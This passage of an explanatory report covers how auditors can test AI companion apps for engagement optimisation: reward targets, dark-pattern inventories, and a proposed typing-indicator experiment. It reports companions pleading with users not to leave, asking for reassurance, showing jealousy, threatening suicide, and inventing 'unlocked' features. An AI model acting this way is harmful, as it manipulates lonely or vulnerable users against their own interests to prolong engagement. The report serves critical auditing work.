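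Approval isn't the same as enjoyment either, since a thumbs-up rates a single reply and comes only from users who bother to press the button. To an auditor, flattery suggests that the company trained the product on approval, while replies that keep raising new questions suggest that it trained on time spent. A company that truthfully denies training on one may still be training on the other.

### What companies say about their goals

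OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said that it watches whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the product is useful. Three months earlier, in its account of the GPT-4o update, it had listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests, without defining the term. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI cites record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes its move into advertising.

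These statements are compatible, because a company can ignore how long people stay and still work hard to bring them back. Chai's retry label raised retention by a quarter but conversation length by under 4%. ChatGPT's low average time per user also fits a company that isn't trying to lengthen sessions. But as at Chai, some of the return visits may be habit.

The evidence on specialist companion apps is less direct. Garcia (2025), who sued Character.AI, alleged before a US Senate committee that the company had designed its chatbots to hook children, partly by "encouraging long conversations". Character.AI has since settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, but the settlements don't establish what the company intended. Chai's paper is stronger evidence of purpose than the testimony or the settlements, because the company's own researchers stated the target. However, it describes Chai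 in 2022 and 2023, and an auditor can't assume that Chai or its competitors use the same target now.

### Documents to ask for

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes most of the records that a company keeps when it changes a chatbot. A judge with the power to demand documents should ask for:

- The metrics that each team has to improve, with exact definitions, because a definition can quietly leave out the heaviest use, as Chai's did with its longest conversations.
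- The definition and weight of every reward that the company uses to train the chatbot or choose its replies. The most revealing detail is how the system labels the last reply before a user leaves.
- The results of all A/B tests, including those of versions that the company rejected.
- The criteria for launching a new version, the names of those who can block it, and any objections that staff raised. At OpenAI in April 2025, the testers' doubts were a better guide than the numbers.

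The A/B tests are especially useful because an auditor can infer the company's priorities from the changes it chose to launch. Suppose that in one year a company launched 24 of the 30 changes it tested that lengthened conversations but lowered enjoyment, and only 3 of the 30 that shortened conversations but raised enjoyment. That company was putting longer conversations ahead of enjoyment, whatever its mission statement says. If it never measured enjoyment, the auditor can't make this comparison, but the company can't credibly claim to have optimised for enjoyment either.

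Whether a product is optimised for time spent depends on whether its team counts an increase as success, and whether any other consideration can overrule that. A target that mentions time isn't enough to show this, because a team might track session length to notice when the product breaks or to catch sessions that have become worryingly long.

### What outsiders can infer

An auditor without access to internal documents can still read what the company has told other audiences. Engineers describe their methods in research papers and job advertisements, and companies explain their income to investors and courts. Companies are often more candid in these sources than on a safety page, because the readers want to know how the business works.

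The auditor can also test the product by sending the same messages from many accounts and counting how often the replies end on a question, a hint or a request to stay. The test needs many accounts because the company may be showing different versions to different people in an A/B test. Repeating it after each update shows whether the replies are drifting in one direction. The auditor needs to test the live app, not just the model underneath it. Chai's reward model chose among the chatbot's finished drafts, so testing the chatbot alone would have missed the reward model's effect.

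Tests like these show what a product does but can't fully explain why. A character may end its replies on a cliffhanger because the company rewarded long conversations, or because the model learned to write from novels, as Chai's did. Comparing the app with the same model before the company's own training would help separate these causes, but that usually requires the company's cooperation. Still, the cliffhanger's effect matters more than its origin when judging whether users stay longer than they would choose.

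### Whether long sessions paid at Character.AI

Long sessions don't reliably make money, which weakens the case for suspecting every companion company. Character.AI had some of the longest on record and still sought bankruptcy protection. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed the next day, in October 2026. Adams reported an average of about 120 minutes a day for 12 million monthly users. His predecessor had reported 80 minutes and 20 million users. If the two averages cover the same kind of user, time per person rose by half while total time fell by a tenth.

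In October 2025, the company began to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Rijo points out that Adams doesn't say whether his figures date from before or after this change. The rise may therefore reflect only which users remained.

Character.AI got better at earning money from the time users spent on it. Its monthly advertising revenue grew from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026, when subscriptions brought in another $2.8 million. But it still had an operating loss of $8 million to $9 million a month. According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month, which was more than its entire revenue.

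That comes to roughly 58 cents in computing costs and 21 cents in advertising revenue per monthly user each month. If both grow in proportion to time, an extra hour of chat costs nearly three times what its advertisements earn. The true ratio is probably lower, because the computing bill may include training new models and because subscribers' chats account for part of it. But on these figures, the company had little to gain from longer free sessions unless they led people to subscribe. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, so anyone who wanted a longer conversation had to subscribe.

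Character.ai had other problems besides high computing costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and the restrictions on under-18s reduced its audience. Other companion apps are growing. PYMNTS puts the category's mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, although this doesn't show whether the apps are profitable.

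In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform in the December 2026 auction with a bid of over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. The platform bid equals about six months of revenue, or less than $3 per monthly user. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

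Character.AI may have been trying to lengthen sessions even though its return was poor, because companies often pursue growth first and hope that profit will follow. A new owner may choose a different target. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the winning bidder and that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. The company says that adults' chat histories will move with the platform so that they can continue their conversations, but that under-18s' data will not. Old chats are also the data a company needs to train a reward model like Chai's. Nothing in the company's announcement suggests that the buyer plans to do this, but an auditor should ask how it will use the chats.

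## Listing the features that prolong a conversation

After establishing what a company optimises for, an auditor lists everything in the product that could keep someone chatting or bring them back, from reward screens to the character's habits of speech. The auditor can use this list to decide what to test, but not to conclude that any feature works, because one that looks manipulative may have no effect, while one that looks innocent may add ten minutes to every visit.

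### Making the inventory

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, developed a method that an auditor can copy. In November 2025, they tested five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) with the same script. Using a factory-reset phone, a researcher signed up, created a character, tried the free features, bought in-app currency, subscribed and then cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then returned and sent a message. Two team members independently annotated the recordings for each app, answering fixed questions such as whether a choice was missing or one button was more prominent than another.

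The annotators counted 276 dark patterns in total, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. These totals are a poor guide to how strongly an app keeps people using it. Nomi has no levels, games or shop, but its total is almost the same as that of Paradot, which has levels, daily rewards and a shop. Many of the patterns concern prices and subscriptions, not time. The annotators also disagreed about when an ordinary sales or engagement device becomes manipulative. An auditor can postpone that argument by describing each feature first and judging whether it is manipulative after the tests.

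A short walk-through only shows what happens to new users, so an auditor should also keep some accounts running for weeks. Because a language model's replies vary, each test needs repeating. A behaviour that never appears in 20 test chats could still occur in up to 14% of chats, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 chats with no cases. A behaviour as serious as a threat of self-harm may need that many.

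The table shows part of an inventory for an invented app. The evidence column describes the kind of evidence that exists for such features in real chatbots, and the rest is made up.

| Feature | When it appears | What it may act on | Evidence for its effect | Can the user switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message from the character while the app is closed | 4 and 25 hours after the last visit | Feeling wanted; guilt about being away | Users' accounts | Yes, using four settings on two screens |
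| Question at the end of a reply | In 18 of 20 replies | Politeness | Users' accounts | No |
| Random prize | Whenever the user spends 50 coins | Hope of a rare item | Comparison with gambling | No, but the user can ignore it |
| Reward for visiting seven days in a row | First visit each day | Reluctance to break the streak | Comparison with games | No |
| Blurred picture | After 15 minutes of free chat | Curiosity | Users' accounts | Only by paying |
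| Request for reassurance | In 3 of 20 chats | Sympathy, guilt | Users' accounts | Asking the character to stop works until the next day |
| Plea in reply to a goodbye | In 7 of 20 goodbyes | Curiosity, guilt, anger | Experiments | No |
| Emotional warning before account deletion | Last screen before deletion | Fear of loss | None beyond its wording | No |

A full inventory would also include the typing indicator, the moving dots that appear before a reply arrives.

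### Checking the list against published classifications

Published lists of dark patterns can help an auditor notice features that a walk-through missed. In 2025, the researchers Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon proposed four "dark addiction patterns". As Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, they reviewed research on how addictions work and then looked for matching features in the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika:

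- **Varying replies.** A message may get a delightful answer or a dull one, and this uncertainty may keep people trying, as it does with a slot machine.
- **Immediate visual presentation.** Five of the chatbots displayed their replies word by word and two faded them in. Shen and Yoon compare this to the graphics on a slot machine, which signal that a reward may be coming.
- **Notifications.** Users may take a message from the character as a sign that it cares about them.
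- **Agreeable replies.** The chatbot agrees with users and makes them feel heard.

Shen and Yoon did not measure whether any of these features changed how long people stayed. The comparison with slot machines is a reasonable hypothesis, but each feature has other explanations. For example, displaying a reply word by word lets people start reading before the model has finished, which could make a visit shorter.

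A much longer list comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) started with dark patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games, social media and other technologies. They removed those that didn't apply to chatbots, worked out how the rest might appear in conversation, and looked for examples, partly by testing chatbots themselves. This left 37 patterns in five groups: personal data (nine), misleading information (eight), engagement (four), false emotional connection (seven) and spending (nine).

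The engagement group contains only auto-play, infinite scrolling, variable rewards and gamification, but patterns from other groups can prolong a chat too. One is making the company's preferred option easier to choose. ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break after a long session, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "Keep chatting" appeared on a large black button while the option to stop was small, plain text reading "This was helpful". If the break test that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed used buttons like these, it would overstate how many people want to continue.

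The 37 patterns are possibilities to check for, and a chatbot may have none of them. Joshi and colleagues describe the effects on users as hypothetical, and some of the patterns are hypothetical too. They had no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments, and had not seen a chatbot company charge people to keep something they already had, such as their companion's memories.

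Users sometimes blame features that don't look like tricks. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about chatbot use that people described as addictive. Among those absorbed in role-play, 22 mentioned being able to customise characters and stories, and six mentioned having several chats at once. Many people value these features, but they still belong on the list.

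### What 16 people in relationships with AI described

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI that began when they were between 18 and 25. They recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and by contacting people who had posted publicly about their experiences. After the interview, which took about an hour, 13 participants also spent a week on a diary study. They responded to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation, by sharing screenshots of their chats, so most of the diary material was selected from old conversations.

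Chen and Hiniker sorted the companions' behaviour into three groups:

- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Companions pushed the relationship forward, took the user's side and acted as if they lived in the same world. One told a user who was travelling about a good restaurant nearby and later claimed to have eaten there on a business trip.
- **Fostering co-dependency.** Companions asked for reassurance, promised always to be there and kept asking questions. One woman said that her companion asked her over and over whether she really loved him.
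- **Violating boundaries.** Companions became jealous or insulting, made conversations sexual when users didn't want it, or started arguments. One threatened suicide when the user tried to end the relationship.

From these accounts, Chen and Hiniker define relationship-based deceptive patterns as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. The definition usefully extends the older lists because these patterns exploit kindness and loyalty rather than the confusion or inertia behind many classic dark patterns. A user may understand what is happening and still feel unable to ignore a companion that seems upset.

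The study can't show how common any of this is, because its participants were 16 volunteers who chose which chats to share, and some had already talked publicly about their relationships. Chen and Hiniker's conclusion that companions are "designed to hold onto their users" also goes further than their evidence, since interviews and screenshots can show what a companion wrote but not why.

They also didn't measure enjoyment or time spent, and participants' reactions varied. One man said that talking about his low mood with his companion had made him feel better, and another thought his was worth $40. The woman whose companion kept turning conversations towards sex found it frustrating. She told it so and they argued, but its behaviour didn't change. An auditor shouldn't assume that people disliked every feature on the list, or that they enjoyed whatever kept them talking.

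Small differences in wording can also matter. One participant's romance began after an AI finished an essay by thanking "my human partner". *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier workshop paper, appears to tell the same story, but with the phrase "my human romantic partner". The shorter version could mean a collaborator on the essay, in which case the user may have introduced the romance herself. An auditor should rely on the original chat logs wherever possible and shouldn't count the two papers as independent evidence.

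### Unprompted messages

Companion apps often send messages in the character's name while the user is away. Rauh and colleagues received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for enabling notifications. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants was visiting her human boyfriend when her Character.AI companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

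Notifications start new visits, so an auditor should look for their effect in return visits before looking at session length. Counting every visit that follows a notification overstates the effect, because some people would have opened the app anyway. Suppose a company randomly selects 1,000 users to receive a notification and another 1,000 to receive nothing. Within an hour, 180 people in the first group and 120 in the second open the app. The notification therefore produced about 60 of the 180 visits. The company can then ask the visitors in both groups whether they were glad they had opened the app.

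### Follow-up questions

Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study said their companions kept the conversation going by asking a question at the end of every turn. When the man who had felt low told his companion he felt better, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. A Replika user said hers always had something else to ask. Hiniker and colleagues describe a similar routine in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which praise the request, answer it, and then offer to do more.

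Some questions are useful. A chatbot that helps someone choose furniture may need to know the size of the room, although Joshi and colleagues list such a question under excessive data collection. A teaser, which holds back something the user would like to know, is more suspicious. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply that mentions something interesting and adds, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". This creates an information gap, the difference between what the user knows and what they want to know, and the user has to send another message to close it.

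To separate the two, the auditor can check whether the chatbot could have given a complete answer without asking. The auditor can also check what the chatbot does when the user clearly signals that they are finished, such as by saying "thanks, that's all I needed". A further question at that point is harder to defend as help. To measure how closing questions affect the time users spend, the company would have to remove them for a random group of users, while keeping the questions the chatbot needs to answer properly.

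### Unpredictable rewards, levels and streaks

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so its replies vary even if nobody intends the variation to act as a reward. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a company could increase this variation to keep people interested. An auditor can ask whether the company has tested different levels of randomness and what result it was looking for. Varied replies alone are weak evidence that a company has done this, because a companion that gave the same answer every time would be tedious.

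Linky has a much clearer case of an unpredictable reward. In its gacha games, users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity. The company sets the odds, so the auditor can ask for them.

Levels and streaks reward people for using the product. Replika, Linky and Paradot all give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and Replika also has a streak reward for logging in every day for a week. All three apps have levels for the user's relationship with a character, and reaching a new level can unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Someone who enjoys the character may therefore have to keep performing certain actions to get more of what they enjoy.

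Users can collect a daily reward in a short visit, so it may improve a company's retention figures without adding much conversation. The auditor can check how many visits end within a minute of the user collecting the reward. If many do, the reward is bringing back people who may have little interest in talking. The auditor should also check what happens after a missed day, because losing six days of progress puts more pressure on the user than missing one small reward.

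### Paid and blurred content

Some apps show users part of something and then ask them to pay for the rest. Joshi and colleagues cite a complaint that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that only paying customers could view. When the user couldn't open the picture, the character suggested they might upgrade together someday. In Paradot, one annotator learned that the character was creating memories, clicked to see them and got an advertisement for a subscription.

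Paywalls don't necessarily lengthen conversations. A daily limit on free messages ends them early for anyone who won't pay, and the company gains only if enough users pay. Advertisements can make time in the app longer than time spent chatting. HiWaifu, for example, played an unskippable full-screen video every time users opened a chat. An auditor should subtract time spent on advertisements before comparing the app with others.

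The most worrying combination is an emotional conflict that costs money to resolve. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that her AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and that she quickly used up her free messages trying to win him back. This may have been a deliberate sales technique, or the character may have argued regardless of the limit. The auditor can test this by comparing how often arguments start on free accounts with few messages left, free accounts with many left, and paid accounts. If arguments cluster just before the limit, the company should explain why.

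### Claims to need the user

A companion can make leaving feel unkind by saying that it is lonely or afraid. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation continued with him giving the support.

One user quoted by Hiniker and colleagues sometimes comforted her companion when it begged her not to abandon it. At other times she asked for a different reply, which made her feel bad, as if she had ignored what it said. Comforting the companion keeps the conversation going, so in a system like Chai's, a reward model trained on continuation would score the plea as a success. A reward model trained on requests for a different reply would score it as a failure whenever she made such a request.

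In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the relationship-seeking AI. But that AI was warmer in several ways at once, so the trial can't isolate the effect of claiming to need the user. A better test would compare two equally warm characters, only one of which asks for reassurance, and measure both enjoyment and time spent.

### Warnings of loss when deleting an account

Shen and colleagues quote Character.AI's 2025 deletion screen, which warned users that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". A warning is reasonable when deletion is permanent, because people may not realise that years of conversation will disappear. The line about love contains no information they need, and seems more likely to make them feel guilty.

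The company could test this by giving half the users who reach the deletion screen a plain warning and a way to download their chats. If fewer people delete their accounts after seeing the emotional version, the wording has an effect. Those who stay may not regret it, so the company should ask both groups a month later whether they are happy with their decision.

Characters may also object when a user says they are leaving. Rauh and colleagues told a character on each of the five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. The Nomi character begged them not to go, and the Replika and Linky characters asked why. The HiWaifu character sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but then described walking away, and the Paradot character replied with only a portrait. The researchers sent only one message per app, so these differences may be due to chance.

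### Built features and learned habits

Someone at the company decided to build the streaks and wrote the deletion screen, but nobody may have planned a jealous remark in a chat. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of jealous lovers and tearful partings, and a model playing a romantic partner may imitate them without anyone asking it to. *CompanionSafe* (2026) reports that, among ten language models tested, even those with strong general safety remained prone to controlling and manipulative behaviour as companions. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, which also suggests that an app doesn't need special companion features to produce some of this behaviour.

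The companion's suicide threat may also have come from its character description. Another user had created the character on Character.AI, based on a fictional character with a mental illness. Character.AI was still responsible for what it let the character say to a user who was trying to leave, but it may be that nobody at the company wrote or wanted the threat.

A participant quoted in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described companions that invented secret features or achievements and claimed the user had "unlocked" them. In a chat log, this would look just like a reward system the developer had built, so the auditor should check whether the features or achievements exist.

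Several comparisons can help identify where a behaviour comes from:

- **The same character on another model.** If the behaviour disappears, the model or its training is the likely source.
- **The same model without the app's instructions.** If the behaviour disappears, the auditor should look at the instructions or the character's description.
- **Different accounts at the same point.** Identical wording, or a plea that always arrives after the fiftieth message, suggests a script or a rule.
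- **Versions before and after training on user data.** If the behaviour becomes more common, the company's training target may be encouraging it.

A habit that the company's training has strengthened is somewhere between a deliberate feature and an accident. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices, even when the model generates a particular reply.

### Whether intent matters

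A designer's intent doesn't affect whether or how a feature lengthens use, whether people enjoy the extra time, or whether they are harmed. A guilt-inducing message feels the same to the user whether a designer wrote it or a model learned it from novels. Rauh and colleagues therefore use a definition under which an interface can be a dark pattern "regardless of designer intent" if it manipulates choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense.

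If the definition doesn't require intent, almost any fault could count as a dark pattern. Joshi and colleagues include hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make with confidence. A companion that gives the wrong date for a battle has misled the user, but it hasn't obviously steered them towards the company's interest. Applying the other parts of the definition strictly addresses this problem, but it requires evidence that the feature benefits the company and works against the user, which an inventory alone can't provide.

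Intent matters more in deciding what to do about a feature. A company can remove a scripted plea in an afternoon, but a learned habit may require retraining and could return with the next model. Someone who built a feature to exploit loneliness also deserves more blame than someone who failed to foresee that it would, and is more likely to try something similar again.

A company's knowledge is often easier to establish than its intent. Suppose a model starts asking users for reassurance, although nobody at the company designed it to, and an A/B test then shows that this adds four minutes to the average session but lowers enjoyment. If the company keeps the behaviour after seeing those results, it has made a choice.

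## Testing whether a typing indicator keeps people waiting

The typing indicator, a row of moving dots or an "is typing" label, is one of the easiest features to test in an audit, because a company can switch it off for a random half of its users and change nothing else. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this in an AI companion and measures curiosity, session length and enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues measured all three, but they varied what the companion wrote after a user said goodbye, such as a promise of "one more thing", rather than the indicator.

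The claim that typing dots keep people in a chat without making it more enjoyable combines separate findings about curiosity, waiting and how people treat machines, so it could be wrong even if all of those findings are right.

### What the dots show

In a chat between two people, the dots appear while the other person is typing. They help people take turns, and they are accurate even if the other person deletes the message before sending it.

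In a chatbot, the dots fill the response delay, the time between the user's message and the reply. The model may need that time to compute its answer, or the app may be holding back a finished one. Some companies have added delays on purpose. The airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained about its instant replies, according to Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*. Researchers on De Freitas's team also gave a companion "proportional response delays" and the label "Jessie is writing…" to make it seem more human, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas.

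Users can't tell a real delay from an added one, and an outside auditor will struggle to, because generation time and simulated typing time both increase with the length of the reply. An auditor with access to the company's logs can compare when each reply was ready with when the app displayed it.

Many chatbots also display their replies word by word. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) describes how general assistants usually show a small animation, such as ChatGPT's pulsating dot, followed by text as the model generates it. Once the words start to appear, users can judge whether the rest is worth waiting for, which they can't do from a typing indicator alone.

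How long people wait also depends on how fast the text appears. At 25 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly 19 words a second, it appears several times faster than most people read, so they hardly wait. But a character that "types" at 40 words a minute would take 45 seconds to send a 30-word reply.

### How the dots might keep someone there

The proposed route has four steps:

1. The user sends a message and the dots appear, which signals that a reply is coming.
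2. The user knows that there will be a reply but not what it will say. This is an information gap. In a theory that the economist George Loewenstein published in 1994, noticing such a gap is what makes people curious.
3. The user waits for the reply instead of leaving.
4. The reply closes the gap but invites another message, perhaps with a question or a hint. The user answers, and the dots come back.

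The second step is weaker when the user has just asked a question, because they already want the answer, with or without the dots. The dots probably add most when the user wasn't expecting another message, for example when they have typed "good night" and are about to close the app. The fourth step depends on what the reply says, because a follow-up question would invite an answer even if it arrived instantly. The indicator at most keeps the user there long enough to see the reply.

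Another reason people might wait is social presence, the feeling that someone is there on the other side of the chat. If the dots make a character feel more like company, users may stay because they are enjoying themselves more, which is the opposite of what a critic of the feature would allege.

People may also wait out of politeness. In *Typing*, an undated newsletter, virginiavila claims that leaving while someone is typing feels like walking away in the middle of their sentence. The newsletter offers no evidence, but many of the people De Freitas and colleagues studied answered a chatbot politely while trying to leave. The most mundane explanation is that the dots show the app hasn't crashed.

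*Together but not together* (Iftikhar, Ma and Huang, 2023) evaluated typing indicators for messaging between people, including some that showed the text as the other person wrote it. These live indicators increased people's sense of being together, according to Brown University's *What are you typing* (2023). Live text leaves less to be curious about, so curiosity about the coming message is unlikely to explain that result.

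### Experiments that varied the indicator

In *The Chatbot is typing*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared two designs of typing indicator in an online experiment. Graphical indicators increased social presence, but only among people who were new to chatbots. The researchers called these results preliminary.

The closest thing to the missing test is a customer service experiment. In *From Seconds to Sentiments*, Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) showed 214 American students a recorded chat in which a customer books a hotel room. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, and showed either moving dots or nothing. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how pleased, delighted and satisfied they were with the interaction.

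Without a typing indicator, the average rating was 5.67 for instant replies, 5.62 for the 5-second delay and 4.40 for the 20-second delay. With the indicator, the rating for the 20-second delay rose to 5.45, so it removed most of the annoyance of a long wait. The indicator made no significant difference at the shorter delays.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to social presence, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a measured step. But they didn't ask whether viewers thought the chatbot had stopped working, which is a natural conclusion after 20 seconds with no sign of activity. Reassurance that it was still working could explain the result just as well.

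The students also couldn't leave, the most important behaviour here, because they had to watch someone else's conversation to the end before filling in a questionnaire. The experiment shows that dots make a long wait more pleasant to watch, but it didn't test whether they make people wait longer.

### Experiments that varied the delay

More researchers have studied delayed replies than typing indicators. In a 2022 experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, 202 students asked a chatbot to help them choose a mobile phone plan. It replied either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. On a 7-point scale, the delay raised users' sense of social presence by 0.69 points among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it by 0.51 points among those who had.

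Novices and experienced users disagreed about the instant chatbot, rating it 3.1 and 4.3 respectively, but both groups gave the slower one about 3.8. People who have never used a chatbot are much rarer now than then, and probably rarer still among companion users, so the results for experienced users are the better guide. Across all students, the delay made almost no difference to their intention to use the chatbot again (4.47 with it and 4.44 without). Chats also lasted about equally long with and without the delay, but students had little reason to linger because the task ended once they had found a plan.

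*The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (Wang and Lo, 2025) did test a companion. For five days, 160 people in Taiwan chatted with one that replied either almost at once or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. Adults aged 18 to 23 were clearly less satisfied with the slow version, rating it 3.29 out of 7 against 4.11 for the fast one. Those aged 56 to 81 rated the slow version slightly higher, at 4.20 against 3.89. Wang and Lo interpret this as a preference for delay among older people, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers asked participants to chat every day and sent them three reminders daily, so the experiment can't show how long people would have stayed by choice.

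*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested longer delays on 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Participants did short work tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving a memo, with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. They all saw a pulsing cursor while they waited, and the text then appeared at the same speed regardless of the delay.

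People sent about as many messages however long they waited for an answer. But those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

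This experiment provides little evidence about whether people stay for pleasure, because Tan and colleagues didn't measure enjoyment and participants had to finish their tasks to be paid. The researchers also analysed only people who completed the survey, so the results exclude anyone who gave up because of the waiting.

In *AI researchers want AI to fake "thinking"*, the technology writer Elgan (2026) objects that a deliberate delay encourages people to believe that an AI thinks the way a person does. He goes too far in saying that participants preferred the slower answers, because each person experienced only one speed. His ethical objection is about honesty and holds without that claim, but a fake delay can mislead users without making them stay longer.

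Only the smallest of these experiments, Zhou and Hu's *Beyond Words* (2024), suggests longer chats. People discussed their hobbies with three versions of a chatbot: one that typed quickly, one that hesitated, and one that hesitated and visibly corrected itself. Chats were longest with the self-correcting version (239 seconds on average) and shortest with the version that only hesitated (162 seconds).

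Only 11 people provided complete data, and the length of their chats varied widely. Corrections take time to display, so the animation itself may account for part of the difference. Six of the 11 liked the self-correcting version best, although one person who noticed it imitating a human found that slightly creepy. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

Several of these experiments found that people were more pleased with the chatbot when it showed typing dots or took a little longer to reply, which counts against treating the indicator as harmful in itself. Added delays also may not prolong conversations, since an extra second shortened them slightly at Chai. A company that wants longer sessions would usually do better to reply quickly, unless the dots lengthen sessions more than the wait shortens them.

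### The missing test

A direct test would randomly assign users of a companion app to one of four versions, with or without typing dots and with a short or long delay before each reply. Two and ten seconds would be reasonable delays. The short delay can't be zero because the dots need time to appear. Every version should use the same model and display each reply all at once, so that word-by-word text doesn't fill the wait. Participants must be free to leave at any time, and any payment must not depend on how long they stay.

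The most direct outcome is how often people leave the app while a reply is on its way. The test should also measure:

- **Session length**, in both messages and minutes. With 20 replies, a 10-second delay adds 160 seconds compared with a 2-second one, even if nobody chooses to stay longer. The auditor should subtract this waiting time before comparing the two delays.
- **Curiosity**, using questions like those of De Freitas and colleagues, who asked people whether they had "wanted to learn what the chatbot would say next".
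- **Enjoyment**, both of the chat so far and of the prospect of continuing it.
- **Regret the next day**, by asking whether users wish they had spent less time on the chat. The question shouldn't mention the dots, and it should go to everyone, including those who left early.

Adding a plain spinning wheel as a third kind of display would help explain the result. A spinner also shows that a reply is coming and that the app is working, but it doesn't suggest that someone is typing. The possible explanations then predict different results:

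| Why people wait | Leaving during a wait | Messages per session | Enjoyment | Dots compared with a spinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Less often | More, if replies raise new questions | May not change | About the same |
| Social presence | Less often | More | Higher | Dots have more effect |
| Politeness | Less often, but more often just after the reply | Little change | Little change | Dots have more effect |
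| Reassurance that the app works | Less often, mainly at the long delay | Little change | Higher at the long delay | About the same |

More than one explanation may be true, so the results may not match any single row. Curiosity can also be enjoyable, as it is when reading a detective story, so higher enjoyment would not rule out curiosity as an explanation.

### How many people the test needs

Researchers often express the size of a difference as d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Suppose sessions average 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. A feature that adds 3 minutes has an effect of d = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, though it would still matter in an app with millions of users.

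The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For d = 0.2:

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

So the test needs about 400 people per group, or 1,600 for the four versions. Adding two groups with a spinner would bring the total to 2,400. Detecting an effect half as large (d = 0.1) would take four times as many people.

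By the same formula, the existing experiments could reliably detect only much larger effects. Kim and colleagues had about 36 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of roughly d = 0.66. Tan and colleagues had about 80 for each delay, enough to detect d = 0.44. In their experiment, that is a difference of more than one message per person, and people sent fewer than six on average.

Some questions need more than 400 people per group. To show that the dots have a bigger effect at the long delay than at the short one, the auditor has to compare two differences, each with its own margin of error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between those effects takes about 780 people per group. Some people won't reply to the next-day question, so if 70% do, the auditor should start with about 570 per group. An equivalence test for enjoyment, with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, needs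 slightly more than 400 per group.

The auditor should also choose one main outcome before the test begins. Testing four independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives about a 19% chance of at least one. The auditor should decide in advance how to report very long sessions, like those Chai left out of its averages.

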